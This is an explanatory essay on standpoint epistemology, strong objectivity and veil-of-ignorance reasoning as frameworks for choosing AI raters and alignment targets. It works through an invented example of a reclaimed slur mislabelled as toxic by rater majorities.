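# Standpoint Epistemology and Strong Objectivity as Foundations for AI Evaluation

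## How human judgment enters AI evaluation, and three views of whose should count

Standpoint epistemology is a family of views, developed mostly by feminist philosophers and social scientists, about how social location (class, gender, race, occupation and so on) shapes what people encounter, notice and can know. Its proponents hold that inquiry that starts from marginalized lives can be more objective than inquiry presented as having no starting point. The philosopher Sandra Harding gave the name "strong objectivity" to the accompanying standard, which requires inquirers to examine their own position and assumptions as critically as their evidence.

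These ideas matter for artificial intelligence because developers use very large numbers of human judgments to build and test AI systems, and somebody has to decide whose judgments to use. One decision is who the evaluators should be, meaning the people or models whose judgments developers use to score or train a system. (People who label data are also called "raters" or "annotators".) Another is what the alignment target should be, meaning the values, principles or preferences that developers train the system to follow.

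### Where the judgments go in

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Most of the deliberate human judgment comes later. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) lists the usual places: comparisons between outputs, written principles, safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming.

In the simplest case, people label comments as toxic or not, and developers use the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts new comments into the same categories. Similar labels can serve as the recorded answers in a benchmark, a fixed set of test items on which a system's score is the share of its answers that match the record. When there is no fixed answer, as with the fluency of a translation, people may score the outputs directly. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a system into behaving badly, and someone must decide which outputs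 count as failures. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) identified 2,667 separate annotation tasks in 1,603 computational linguistics papers from 2018 to 2025.

Preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes more explaining. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Raters rank several possible outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
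2. If more than one rater ranked the same outputs, developers combine the rankings.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any possible output a score predicting how well it would rank.
4. They adjust the language model until it tends to produce outputs with higher scores.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. The third step commonly relies on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

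P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The same r applies to every rater. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model of this kind assumes that all raters share the same underlying preference. If eight out of ten raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap is the same whether ten like-minded raters each choose A four times in five, or eight firmly prefer A and two firmly prefer B.

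Developers can also write a list of principles and have a language model do the ranking by applying them, a method called constitutional AI. The human judgment then comes mostly from whoever wrote the list, normally the developer's own staff. Coyne describes a variant, collective constitutional AI, in which an outside body chosen to be representative picks the principles. Companies combine these methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes both paid workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and training that aims at the values in a written constitution.

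### One message, ten raters

This report uses an invented example from here on. A gay user greets a friend online with a reclaimed slur, a long-standing insult that some members of the insulted group now use among themselves with affection or pride. The message ends up in a dataset for training a toxicity filter. Of the ten raters who judge it, eight call it toxic and two, both gay, call it harmless. The dataset records it as "toxic".

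Someone first had to select the message. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that keyword search was the most common way of choosing items, used for 73 of the datasets. A search for a slur, for example, often returns only the text, without the context the friend would have relied on, such as who was writing, what the two had said before and how they usually talk.

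The next step is recruiting raters. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how this was done for a toxicity study at Google and its unit Jigsaw. An outside company looked for English speakers in the United States aged 18 to 35 and gave them 50 screening questions. Candidates needed at least 75% accuracy, and the company took the highest scorers. The researchers kept ambiguous examples about the relevant identity groups out of the screener, because including them would have meant asserting a correct answer. A less careful screener might include something like our greeting, with "toxic" as the right answer, which would count against the two gay raters before they had started. Lack of a computer can also exclude people before any screening. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, reports that about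 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable.

The instructions further narrow what raters can express. Goyal and colleagues' raters saw toxicity defined as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion, and answered on a four-point scale that included "unsure". The definition doesn't specify which people or which discussion, so one rater might picture a friend reading the comment and another might picture strangers scrolling past, and both would be following the instructions. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, asked more precisely. They had gender-queer raters judge each text twice, once supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once supposing that the author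 did not. A single question would not record the difference between those judgments.

Evaluations now record each rater's answer as a number, usually without a reason. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) instead had 30 crowd workers note beside each fairness judgment which parts of their own background had seemed relevant. Reasons would help with interpreting a lone dissenting label, which may come from someone who knows how the words are used or from someone who wasn't paying attention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer such questions without a settled view. In their experiments, dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. So it would be a mistake to treat every minority label as a suppressed perspective.

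Developers try to remove careless raters, usually by checking how often they agree with other raters. *SLVMEval* (2026), a benchmark for generated video, flagged workers who repeatedly dissented on samples where, for example, four out of five others agreed. It manually reviewed anyone flagged several times and excluded 227 workers in all. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a dataset on common-sense reasoning about durations, estimated each worker's competence statistically, discarded all the labels of the lowest scorer, recalculated agreement, and repeated this until agreement reached a set threshold.

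That is reasonable where a question has a right answer that most people can see, but it gives an odd result for the greeting. Eight of the nine raters compared with each gay rater agree with one another, which is above the four-in-five mark. The ten raters make 45 pairs, of which 29, or 64%, agree. Removing the two gay raters, who dissented, leaves 28 pairs that all agree. This appears to improve the data by raising agreement from 64% to 100%.

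Even if dissenting ratings survive, a majority vote overrides them. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of how researchers evaluate long model-written texts, found that only around 30% of papers report how they resolved disagreements. Majority vote was the most common method, at 38%, followed by averaging, at 24%. Many projects also use fewer than ten raters. Goyal and colleagues collected five ratings per comment from each of their rater pools. There are 252 ways to draw five raters from our ten, and "toxic" wins in all of them because at most two of the five would disagree. In 56 of these draws, the panel includes neither gay rater, so the label appears unanimous.

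Only the gold label, the single answer recorded as correct, remains. The eight-to-two split is gone and, as Arzberger and colleagues observe of pipelines like this, so is any record of who held which view. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that published papers often leave out raters' social backgrounds, their training and how disagreements were settled. Filters are then scored against the gold label, so letting the greeting through counts as an error and deleting it counts as correct.

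Developers could keep more of the individual judgments that raters make. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists datasets that preserve individual labels along with facts about the raters, and Goyal and colleagues released all 382,500 of their individual annotations. But current practice may be moving in the opposite direction. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from people producing labels to people checking labels proposed by a model, and report that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to dispute it.

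Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that members of the targeted groups disagree a good deal among themselves about reclaimed slurs, so a real panel would not split as neatly between gay and straight raters as the one in the example.

### Who judges, and what the system should follow

Someone might object to the greeting's label because the wrong people judged it, or because the filter has the wrong purpose, whoever does the judging. The first complaint is about evaluators and the second is about the alignment target. They are easy to confuse, but answering one does not answer the other. A platform could hire only gay raters and have them apply a company policy that bans the word outright. Or it could adopt a policy drafted by gay users and pay a general pool of raters to apply it.

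Preference training blurs this distinction because developers fit the reward model to the ratings, which then both measure the outputs and serve as the system's training target. A written constitution keeps measurement and target further apart, since one group can write the principles while other people, or a model, judge whether an output meets them.

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, give evidence about something independent of the designers, or have authority, meaning a say in what the system does because of whom they represent. The raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on preferences, mainly had the first role. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers, and they tended to pass over candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of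 the time. If raters are extending the designers' judgment, the two gay raters have simply misjudged what the designers wanted. If raters are giving evidence, those two labels might be the most informative of the ten, and if raters have authority, the labels count as two of the ten votes.

Questions of fact also need to be separated from questions of value. Whether the greeting or its deletion harms anyone is largely a question of fact, such as whether the friend felt demeaned or whether deleting the message drives gay users off the platform. People can be wrong about such things, and some may be better placed than others to get them right. How much a harm should weigh is a question of value. Two raters could agree that the word would hurt one reader in a hundred and that deletion would annoy the two friends, and still disagree about whether the message should stay up.

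The label "toxic" combines both questions. Chance and colleagues partly separated them by asking raters whether a use of a slur was derogatory and, separately, whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech. What a community finds offensive is an intermediate case. It is a fact about the community's values, and Coyne treats it as a kind of evidence. A good survey can establish this fact, but not that the community is right or that the filter ought to follow it.

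The two distinctions do not correspond, because evaluators weigh harms as well as detect them, and a target such as "avoid harm" has no specific content until somebody finds out what the harms are.

### Three positions

Each of the following can serve as an answer about evaluators, about the target, or about both.

One view starts from **marginalized standpoints**. It holds that evaluation and the choice of values should begin from the lives of the people a system is most likely to fail, and should use what they have learned about how it fails them. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, distinguish having a standpoint from merely belonging to a marginalized group, because a standpoint takes critical reflection. In the greeting example, evaluation would begin with gay users who have thought about the word and what happens when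 platforms police it.

People should choose a system's principles behind a **veil of ignorance**, without knowing which position they will occupy once it is running. Someone choosing a rule on reclaimed slurs would not know whether they would be the sender, the friend, a gay stranger who hates the word, or a straight bystander.

One view is that **every judgment should count equally**, whoever makes it. A rule fixed in advance combines the judgments into one. If eight of ten people judge the greeting toxic, majority vote labels it toxic, and averaging rates it 80% toxic.

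## The case for standpoint theory and strong objectivity

The idea of starting from marginalized standpoints comes from a Marxist argument about factory workers. Feminist writers of the 1970s and 1980s kept the structure of that argument and applied it to women's work. Harding then used it to explain what goes wrong in research when everyone involved makes the same assumption.

### From the factory to the "outsider within"

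The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the theory back to Hegel, who thought the relation between a master and a slave was easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx and Engels, and later the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, made a similar claim about capitalists and workers.

Marx's central example was the sale of labor. In the market, it is a contract between two free people who agree on a price. Marx then looked at the factory, where the worker produces more value than the wage covers and the employer keeps the difference. Someone in the factory can see the contract too, but someone who looked only at the contract would never find this surplus.

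The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives several reasons why workers were supposed to be well placed to see this. They deal with production every day, and they have an interest in knowing whom the system serves. Workers who come to see themselves as a class able to change the system, and who act on that belief, also help to make it true. They know it in the way people know what they are deliberately doing.

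The sociologist Dorothy Smith applied this way of thinking to her own discipline in the 1970s. Before anyone can spend the day on abstract concepts, someone has to cook, clean and look after children and the sick, and this was usually a woman. *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) retells Smith's argument that the better women did this work, the more it looked to men like a natural activity rather than work. Smith proposed starting with an ordinary day as the person living it sees it, then asking which institutions had arranged the day that way. *Feminist Philosophy of Science* (Wylie, 2012) describes studies in which Smith and Alison Griffith did this for schooling, looking at the tutoring, packed lunches and other unpaid help that schools expected from mothers.

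The political theorist Nancy Hartsock (1983), in *The Feminist Standpoint*, gave the theory its most explicit form. Put in plainer words, her essay defines a standpoint by five claims:

1. People's material lives, above all their work, limit what they can understand about society.
2. If the lives of two groups have opposed structures, each group's picture of society will invert the other's, and the rulers' picture will be partial and perverse.
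3. The rulers' picture is not simply false, because they have the power to arrange the world to fit it, and everyone has to live in that world.
4. The oppressed group therefore has to struggle for its own picture, through analysis and through efforts to change things.
5. That picture exposes existing relations as inhuman and points beyond them.

The third claim explains the fourth. Workers buy and sell like everyone else, so the market view is part of their daily lives too, and being a worker isn't enough to escape it. For the same reason, Hartsock wrote of a "feminist" standpoint rather than a "female" one. She based her analysis on housework and childrearing. She pictured Marx's worker going home from the factory, now striding in front while a woman follows with the groceries, the baby and the diapers.

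Two parts of the essay are harder to defend today. Hartsock relied partly on a psychoanalytic theory about how boys and girls separate from their mothers, which Wylie considers too crude to be plausible. She also set aside differences of race and class among women, somewhat reluctantly, because she saw that this could make lesbians and women of color invisible.

In *Learning from the Outsider Within*, Patricia Hill Collins (1986) started from one of the groups that this simplification left out. In 1940 almost 60% of employed Black women in the United States were domestic workers. They knew white households intimately and also knew they would never belong to them, a position Collins calls the "outsider within". One of her examples comes from Judith Rollins, who worked as a domestic for six months as part of her research. While Rollins ate lunch in the kitchen, her employers talked as if she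 were not there. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they gave no sign of noticing.

Collins thought Black women in sociology were in a comparable position. They had learned the discipline's assumptions about "the family" or the causes of poverty, and they were also familiar with lives that those assumptions described badly. But she thought the outline of the resulting standpoint might be unclear to Black women themselves, and she saw clarifying it as a job for Black women intellectuals.

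By the late 1980s some critics of science had gone further and treated every claim to knowledge as a move in a struggle for power. In *Situated Knowledges*, the historian of science Donna Haraway (1988) admitted that she had found this view tempting and then alarming, because it left feminists unable to say that their own accounts were any better. She rejected both this view and its opposite, the idea of seeing everything from nowhere, which she called the "god trick". She proposed instead "situated knowledges", views from particular places whose holders can answer for what they see and how they came to see it. She applied this to instruments as well as people. A satellite camera and an insect's eye each pick up some things and miss others, but their images still have value.

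### Harding's argument

Harding begins by noting that feminist researchers in biology and the social sciences had found a great deal of sexist bias in respected work by researchers who had aimed at neutrality. These critics had openly political motives, so on the usual view of objectivity they should have done worse. Harding asks why they had so often done better.

Harding thinks carelessness only partly explains the earlier scientists' mistakes, because no amount of care would have prevented some of the errors. She uses the term "spontaneous feminist empiricism" for the view that those scientists were careless and the feminists followed the rules properly. She grants that this view is attractive, since scientists can accept it without giving up anything they believe about method.

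Scientists usually catch a bias when a team with different values repeats an experiment. If the first team's values affected its result, the two results will tend to differ, and somebody will look into it. This works reasonably well for values on which scientists disagree. But if every team shares an assumption, all their results will reflect it, and comparing them won't reveal it. Ordinary scientific method has no procedure for finding such assumptions and doesn't encourage scientists to seek out observers who lack them.

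The way a community chooses its members can make its shared assumptions harder to detect. Harding imagines a scientific community that excludes all African Americans and all women, in a society stratified by race and sex. Even if its members checked one another's work scrupulously, they would be unlikely to identify racist and sexist assumptions from which they all benefit, intentionally or not.

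These assumptions also enter research before any testing starts. Philosophers of science often separate the "context of discovery", in which researchers choose problems and form hypotheses, from the "context of justification", in which they test them. The rules of method mostly govern testing. By then, someone has already decided what needs explaining, which concepts to use and which hypotheses are worth testing, and researchers can test a hypothesis flawlessly without examining those decisions.

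Harding's way to find an assumption that everyone in a group shares is to start from the lives of people it doesn't fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Terri Elliott. One person walks up to a building and sees the entrance. Another, in a wheelchair, sees stairs and no ramp. Looking at the door more carefully wouldn't help the first person notice the problem, because nothing in that person's day raises the question of how people get in.

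Harding concludes that objectivity requires more scrutiny of the inquirer, a standard she calls strong objectivity. She argues that researchers should put themselves and their society on "the same critical, causal plane" as whatever they study. If they look for the social causes of their subjects' beliefs, they should also look for the social causes of their own, including the beliefs they think are true.

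Harding calls the conventional standard of objectivity weak. She argues that in practice it removes only the values that differ among people the community already counts as qualified, so it misses the values they share. She also objects that in principle it requires researchers to eliminate all social values, although some do no harm to research and some help. She adds that values that advance democracy have systematically led to less distorted beliefs than other values. That is a large historical generalization, but her argument about shared assumptions doesn't depend on it.

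Harding also considers a friendly objection that neutrality could remain the goal if scientific method were extended to cover the choice of questions. Starting from marginalized lives would then be one more technique for reaching neutral results. She replies that the results would still not be neutral, because they would reflect the thought of a particular time, including assumptions that later generations will notice. She adds that it would be odd to tell researchers to adopt a political commitment in order to produce findings that show no trace of one.

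The first half of this argument seems to me hard to resist, so long as the assumption really is shared.

People who all make the same assumption cannot discover it by comparing their views. Harding's further claim is less secure. She writes that a maximally critical study of scientists is possible "only" from the perspective of people whom they have marginalized, but a historian a century later or a visitor from another culture might spot the same assumption. Harding herself says that shared assumptions become visible to people at other times and places. Marginalized people are also available now, and they are harmed when the assumption is wrong. That is a good reason to expect them to notice it more often, but it does not show that only they can.

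### A rule about where questions begin

In Harding's account, marginalized lives supply research problems and agendas. The answers may lie elsewhere, often in the beliefs and activities of the people at the center who make policy. Someone who starts from women's lives may ask why care work falls mainly to women and what the economy gains from this. Interviews with women might help answer these questions, but so might tax law, payroll records and school board minutes. Critics often take Harding to mean that researchers should believe whatever marginalized people say, which she has repeatedly denied.

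Harding also argues that people outside a group can think from the lives of its members. Hegel did this with slaves, and Marx and Lukács with factory workers, without belonging to those groups. Men such as John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass produced feminist ideas by thinking from women's lives, as women had taught them to do. Harding requires outsiders to learn a group's history, listen attentively, take risks for its causes and examine how they themselves contribute to its disadvantage. In political movements, she wants women to direct the agenda as well as inspire it.

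There is also no single ideal life to start from, because women differ by class, race, religion and much else, and some of them gain from arrangements that harm others. Harding wants researchers to start from many such lives in turn, including ones that conflict. She accepts that this sounds overwhelming, but points out that anthropologists, conflict negotiators and mothers do something like it all the time. A good starting point is necessary for maximizing objectivity but does not guarantee it.

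In the example of the gay user's greeting, starting from gay users' lives would mean asking questions that the labeling task left out, rather than recording "harmless" because the two gay raters chose it. One question is whether the filter deletes more messages from gay users than from others. Another is what people do after it deletes one. The platform could use its own logs to answer the first question, and it might find that the filter does not delete more messages from gay users.

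### How the three theses fit together

Standpoint theorists usually combine three claims. The situated knowledge thesis is that what people are in a position to know depends on their social location. The achievement thesis is that people must work to gain a standpoint, meaning a critical understanding of how social location shapes knowledge, and do not get one automatically from their location. The epistemic advantage thesis is that marginalized standpoints give better access to some truths, mainly about how marginalization works.

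The advantage thesis depends on the situated knowledge thesis, since no social location could be better for knowing something if location made no difference. The reverse is not true, because someone could accept that social location affects what people know and still think that all locations are equally good, or that powerful people are best placed to know.

The achievement thesis limits the advantage thesis. Without it, standpoint theorists would have to say that every woman understands sexism better than any man, simply by being a woman. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) observes that critics often attribute this doctrine of automatic privilege to the theory, and doubts that any standpoint theorist has held it. The achievement thesis also depends on the other two theses. People develop a standpoint from their experience of a social location, and if the standpoint didn't help them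 understand anything better, it would be hard to see what they had achieved.

The naming of sexual harassment shows why the work matters. The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes how Carmita Wood left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's unwanted advances. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for her reason, and the office turned her down. Many other women had similar experiences, but each tended to think of hers as bad luck. They saw a pattern only when they met and compared experiences, and they then had to find words for it. Wylie's 2012 address describes a "shock of recognition" that recurs in accounts of such meetings. The women already had the experience, so their social location alone was not enough to show them the pattern. Once it had a name, researchers could measure it and employers could forbid it.

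None of this implies that oppressed people know better in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that a complete standpoint theory must specify whose perspective has the advantage, on which subjects, compared with whom, and why. It must also specify what kind of advantage this is and how people can gain access to it. Many limited claims of this sort are uncontroversial. For example, car mechanics know better than most drivers what is wrong with a car, because they repair cars. Similarly, one could claim that gay users who have thought about the word in the greeting are more reliable than most straight raters at telling affectionate uses from hostile ones, because they have met more of both. That claim might be false, but it is specific enough to test, and it doesn't imply that those users are better at judging medical advice, or even insults aimed at some other group.

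### "Man the hunter"

Wylie's address recounts a case from anthropology that closely fits Harding's argument. For much of the twentieth century, a leading theory of human evolution was that hunting had made us human. According to this theory, our ancestors needed intelligence and cooperation to bring down large animals, and men did the hunting. Women appeared mostly as dependents waiting to be fed.

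Some of the support came from studies of living peoples whom anthropologists called hunters or hunter-gatherers. When ethnographers began to pay attention to women's daily work in these societies, they found that in many regions women's foraging provided as much as 70% of the group's food. Women also traveled widely and often knew the local ecology better than anyone, so they had a large say in where the group moved next.

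The vocabulary of the earlier records had partly concealed this. Ethnographers wrote that a man who caught a small animal had hunted it, but that a woman who caught one had gathered it. Two ethnographers with the same training could have agreed on every entry, and a tally of their notes would still have understated how much hunting women did. More fieldwork of the same kind would have added entries with the same fault.

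The first correction had its own faults. Some feminist anthropologists proposed that women's foraging, rather than men's hunting, drove human evolution. Within about ten years, other feminists objected that this "woman the gatherer" theory kept an assumption its proponents should have questioned: that a fixed division of labor between the sexes goes back to deep prehistory. Evidence from present-day foragers or the researchers' own societies could not establish that. Starting from women's lives had led to a better question and then to a mistaken answer that further criticism had to correct, roughly as one would expect from Harding's distinction between questions and answers.

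The archaeologist Joan Gero found that a similar assumption had shaped the choice of a research problem. Specialists had long described the Paleoindians, early inhabitants of the Americas, as hunters of mammoth and bison. Their central problem was therefore to explain whether foragers replaced the hunters when those animals died out, or the hunters themselves changed. Gero noticed that men in the field mostly studied spear points and kill sites, while women mostly studied wear and residues on simpler stone tools. The women's research showed that Paleoindians had eaten a wide range of foods, but colleagues cited it less unless a man was a co-author, and the finding went largely unnoticed. If Paleoindians had foraged all along, the field's central problem rested on a false premise, which even careful tests of the two answers would not have revealed.

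If neutrality is no longer the test, the later accounts can still be judged by ordinary scientific virtues. Wylie's 2003 essay proposes a list that includes fit with the evidence, internal consistency, explanatory power and agreement with well-established knowledge. Researchers cannot maximize all of these at once, and must choose which to favor according to the problem. Still, an account that covers what women ate, carried and caught fits more of the evidence than one that leaves it out, and readers can see that whatever their politics.

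These cases show that politically motivated researchers can find errors that others have missed, but not how often political motives mislead researchers, because standpoint theorists choose successes as their examples. Wylie reports that women gave 80% of the presentations at the first major conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, although they made up 36% of the members of the main professional society. Yet more than half of the women who answered her survey said that they were not feminists. Wylie hypothesizes that being professional insiders but gender outsiders had been enough to make them question the field's assumptions. If so, social location can sometimes prompt such questioning without a fully developed standpoint.

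### Longino's alternative

The philosopher Helen Longino agrees with Harding about the danger of shared assumptions but proposes a different remedy. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that data alone never determine what they are evidence for. Researchers need background beliefs to connect data to hypotheses, and values can enter their reasoning through those beliefs. In the hunting debate, one of her examples, a chipped stone may be evidence of men killing animals or of women preparing plants, depending on what a researcher already believes about who made such tools.

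Longino argues that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals, and that a community is more objective the better it exposes background beliefs to criticism. She sets four conditions, none of which gives special credit to any group's perspective. The community must have recognized places to publish criticism. It must share some standards that critics can appeal to. Its members must change their views in response to criticism over time. And they must share intellectual authority equally, so that a view doesn't prevail merely because powerful people hold it.

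Longino's account fits the hunting case about as well as Harding's does. Anthropology improved when people with different background beliefs joined the argument, and again when some of them criticized "woman the gatherer". Longino can explain both improvements without supposing that women or feminists had a better view. She also doubts that anyone could rank standpoints without a neutral position to judge them from, an objection closely related to the charge of relativism.

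Harding would reply that open criticism does little for people who are excluded from the discussion, or whose questions sound political to others when they are included. Longino's condition of equal authority addresses part of this worry, and Wylie, following the philosopher Kristen Intemann, thinks that standpoint theory and a sophisticated empiricism are compatible. In practice, the two approaches differ most when not everyone can be included. Suppose a developer can afford five reviewers for a toxicity benchmark. Longino's account favors five people with different values who can criticize one another on equal terms. Harding's gives the developer a reason to look first for people whom existing filters have failed.

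### A benchmark on which everyone agrees

Harding was writing about scientists, but her argument carries over easily to raters, because developers so often treat agreement among raters as a sign of quality. A little algebra, which is not hers, shows the difficulty. Suppose that a message has a correct toxicity score t, and that rater i gives it the score

x_i = t + b + e_i

where b is the effect of an assumption that all the raters share and e_i is that rater's individual error. The difference between any two raters is

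x_i − x_j = e_i − e_j

The shared assumption, b, drops out of the differences between raters, so any measure of agreement that depends only on those differences will be the same whether b is zero or enormous. Averaging over more raters doesn't remove b either, because the individual errors tend to cancel out and the average settles on t + b.

Suppose the correct score for the greeting is 10 out of 100, the shared assumption adds 60, and individual errors are typically about 5 points. The raters' scores will cluster around 70. Increasing the number of raters from ten to a thousand reduces the standard error of the average from about 1.6 points to about 0.16, but the average will still be about 60 points too high.

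This argument assumes that there is a correct score, which is easier to accept for questions of fact than for questions of value. It implies only that we can't tell from agreement alone whether the raters are all right or all wrong, not that agreement is suspicious in itself.

Screening raters for agreement with the designers can make this worse. Individual errors may shrink, so agreement rises, while b stays the same or grows.

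The two gay raters on the invented panel were useful because they did not share the other raters' assumption about the word, and their disagreement revealed it. But all ten raters may have shared a second assumption, that a person can judge a greeting between friends from its text alone. The designers built this assumption into the task by showing the raters only the text. If the two gay raters had also called the message toxic because they could not tell that a friend had sent it, all ten would have agreed. Someone who began with the two friends and how they talk to each other would have asked early on why the raters couldn't see who was speaking.

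## The case for choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Harding's remedy for bias is to bring in more perspectives, whereas the American philosopher John Rawls proposed withholding information. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew what place they would have in it. He called this imagined situation the "original position" and the missing knowledge a "veil of ignorance".

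In AI, the veil of ignorance applies mainly to choosing the alignment target. Rawls's choosers agree on general principles, so someone would still have to judge whether a particular output meets them.

### What the choosers know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* compares Rawls with John Locke, whose seventeenth-century social contract also started from free and equal people. The people in Locke's contract knew everything about themselves, so the rich could use their stronger bargaining position. Locke therefore thought women, and men without enough property, could rationally agree to a constitution that gave them no vote. Rawls thought that people's knowledge of themselves made the contract unjust.

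Rawls's choosers, whom he calls "the parties", don't know their class, wealth, race, gender, talents or intelligence. They don't know their religion, what they think makes a life worth living, or their society's history and how rich it is. They do know the generally accepted findings of psychology, economics and biology, and that goods are moderately scarce. They also know that almost any life goes better with certain "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect.

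Each party tries to do as well as possible for one person, like a trustee acting for a client. That person could turn out to be anyone, so even a party that isn't kind has to care how a principle treats people in every position. Rawls argues that if the situation is fair and the parties take account of all the relevant information, the principles they agree on will be fair too. Much of the later criticism is about whether the parties have all that information.

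Rawls meant the original position to help people work out what follows from things they already believe. Most people accept, for instance, that being white or wealthy is no reason to have a larger say in government. They should therefore distrust a principle that appeals to white or wealthy people only once they know their own race or wealth. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody, but Rawls didn't claim that it did.

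### Protecting the worst-off or raising the average

Rawls thought that the parties would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. They would then accept economic inequalities only if these made the least advantaged people as well off as possible, a rule he called the "difference principle". The reasoning behind it is known as maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

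The economist John Harsanyi had used much the same device in the 1950s, before Rawls's first paper on the subject, and came to a different conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, restates the argument. The chooser assumes an equal chance of being each of the n people in a society and maximizes expected utility, where utility measures how much a person's situation matters to that person. The expected utility is

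(u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n) / n

which is just the average utility of the members.

Suppose that four people harvest 4, 8, 12 and 16 sacks of apples, and that they can have one of two AI assistants.

| | Harvests | Smallest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Assistant that helps the poorest | 8, 8, 12, 16 | 8 | 11 |
| Assistant that helps the richest | 4, 8, 12, 24 | 4 | 12 |

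Under maximin, the parties choose the assistant that helps the poorest, because 8 is more than 4. They would choose it even if the other assistant raised the richest person's harvest to 2,400. Someone who wanted the highest average harvest would choose the assistant that helps the richest.

Harsanyi, though, averages utility rather than sacks. The two assistants differ only in that one raises the poorest person's harvest from 4 sacks to 8 and the other raises the richest person's from 16 to 24, so Harsanyi's chooser compares the utility gains u(8) − u(4) and u(24) − u(16). If every sack is worth the same to everyone, the gains are 4 and 8, and the chooser helps the richest. If utility rises with the square root of the harvest, the gains are 0.83 and 0.90, and the chooser still narrowly favors the richest. If it rises with the logarithm, so that doubling a harvest is always worth the same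 amount, the gains are 0.69 and 0.41, and the chooser helps the poorest. Harsanyi's approach can therefore strongly favor poor people when they would benefit more from each sack, but it gives them no extra weight for being poor.

The Stanford entry also mentions an intermediate proposal by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which gives more weight to people who are worse off, but not all of it. If the weights are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from poorest to richest, and each sack counts as one unit of utility, helping the poorest adds 1.6 to the weighted total and helping the richest adds 0.8. If the assistant could give the poorest person only one more sack, that would add 0.4, so this rule would switch to helping the richest, while maximin would still help the poorest.

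Harsanyi thought maximin was an absurd guide to decisions. Suppose someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid local job or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin this person has to stay in New York, however small the risk. Harsanyi also imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Under the difference principle, the doctor has to give the drug to the patient with cancer, who is worse off.

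Rawls objected to assigning probabilities without evidence. Harsanyi replied that people who use maximin assign probabilities too, whether they admit it or not, because they act as if the worst outcome were almost certain. In the harvest example, the choice depends on these probabilities. The chance of being the poorest person is 25%, but a chooser who valued every sack equally would prefer the assistant that helps the poorest only if that chance were above 40%, with the other three positions sharing the remaining chance equally.

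These examples weaken Rawls's argument less than they seem to, because he didn't recommend maximin for everyday decisions. He thought it reasonable when people have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could otherwise end up with something intolerable. A choice between whole societies might meet these conditions, since one of them might permit slavery or religious persecution. In 1974 he added that maximin was not meant for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Whether choosing principles for an AI system is a small-scale question presumably depends on how much of people's lives the system affects.

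Rawls had a better objection to the way Harsanyi's chooser takes people's desires as given. Harsanyi's "thin" veil hides only which person the chooser will be, while Rawls's "thick" veil also hides what everyone wants. Behind the thin veil, if a society has taught many people to be racist, satisfying their racist preferences counts in favor of a policy. In the case of the reclaimed-slur greeting, some users may simply dislike seeing gay people being affectionate, and their displeasure would go into the average as a reason to delete it. Rawls's parties can't make this mistake, because they don't know about anyone's displeasure. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) argues that the disagreement comes from different moral ideals rather than a technical dispute about decisions under uncertainty. That seems correct here, since no theory of probability could settle whether prejudice should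 count.

### Gabriel's proposal for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about morality. Even someone who had found the correct moral theory couldn't persuade everyone else by argument, so building that theory into powerful systems would impose it on them. Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles. He suggests that one such way is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they were or what they believed.

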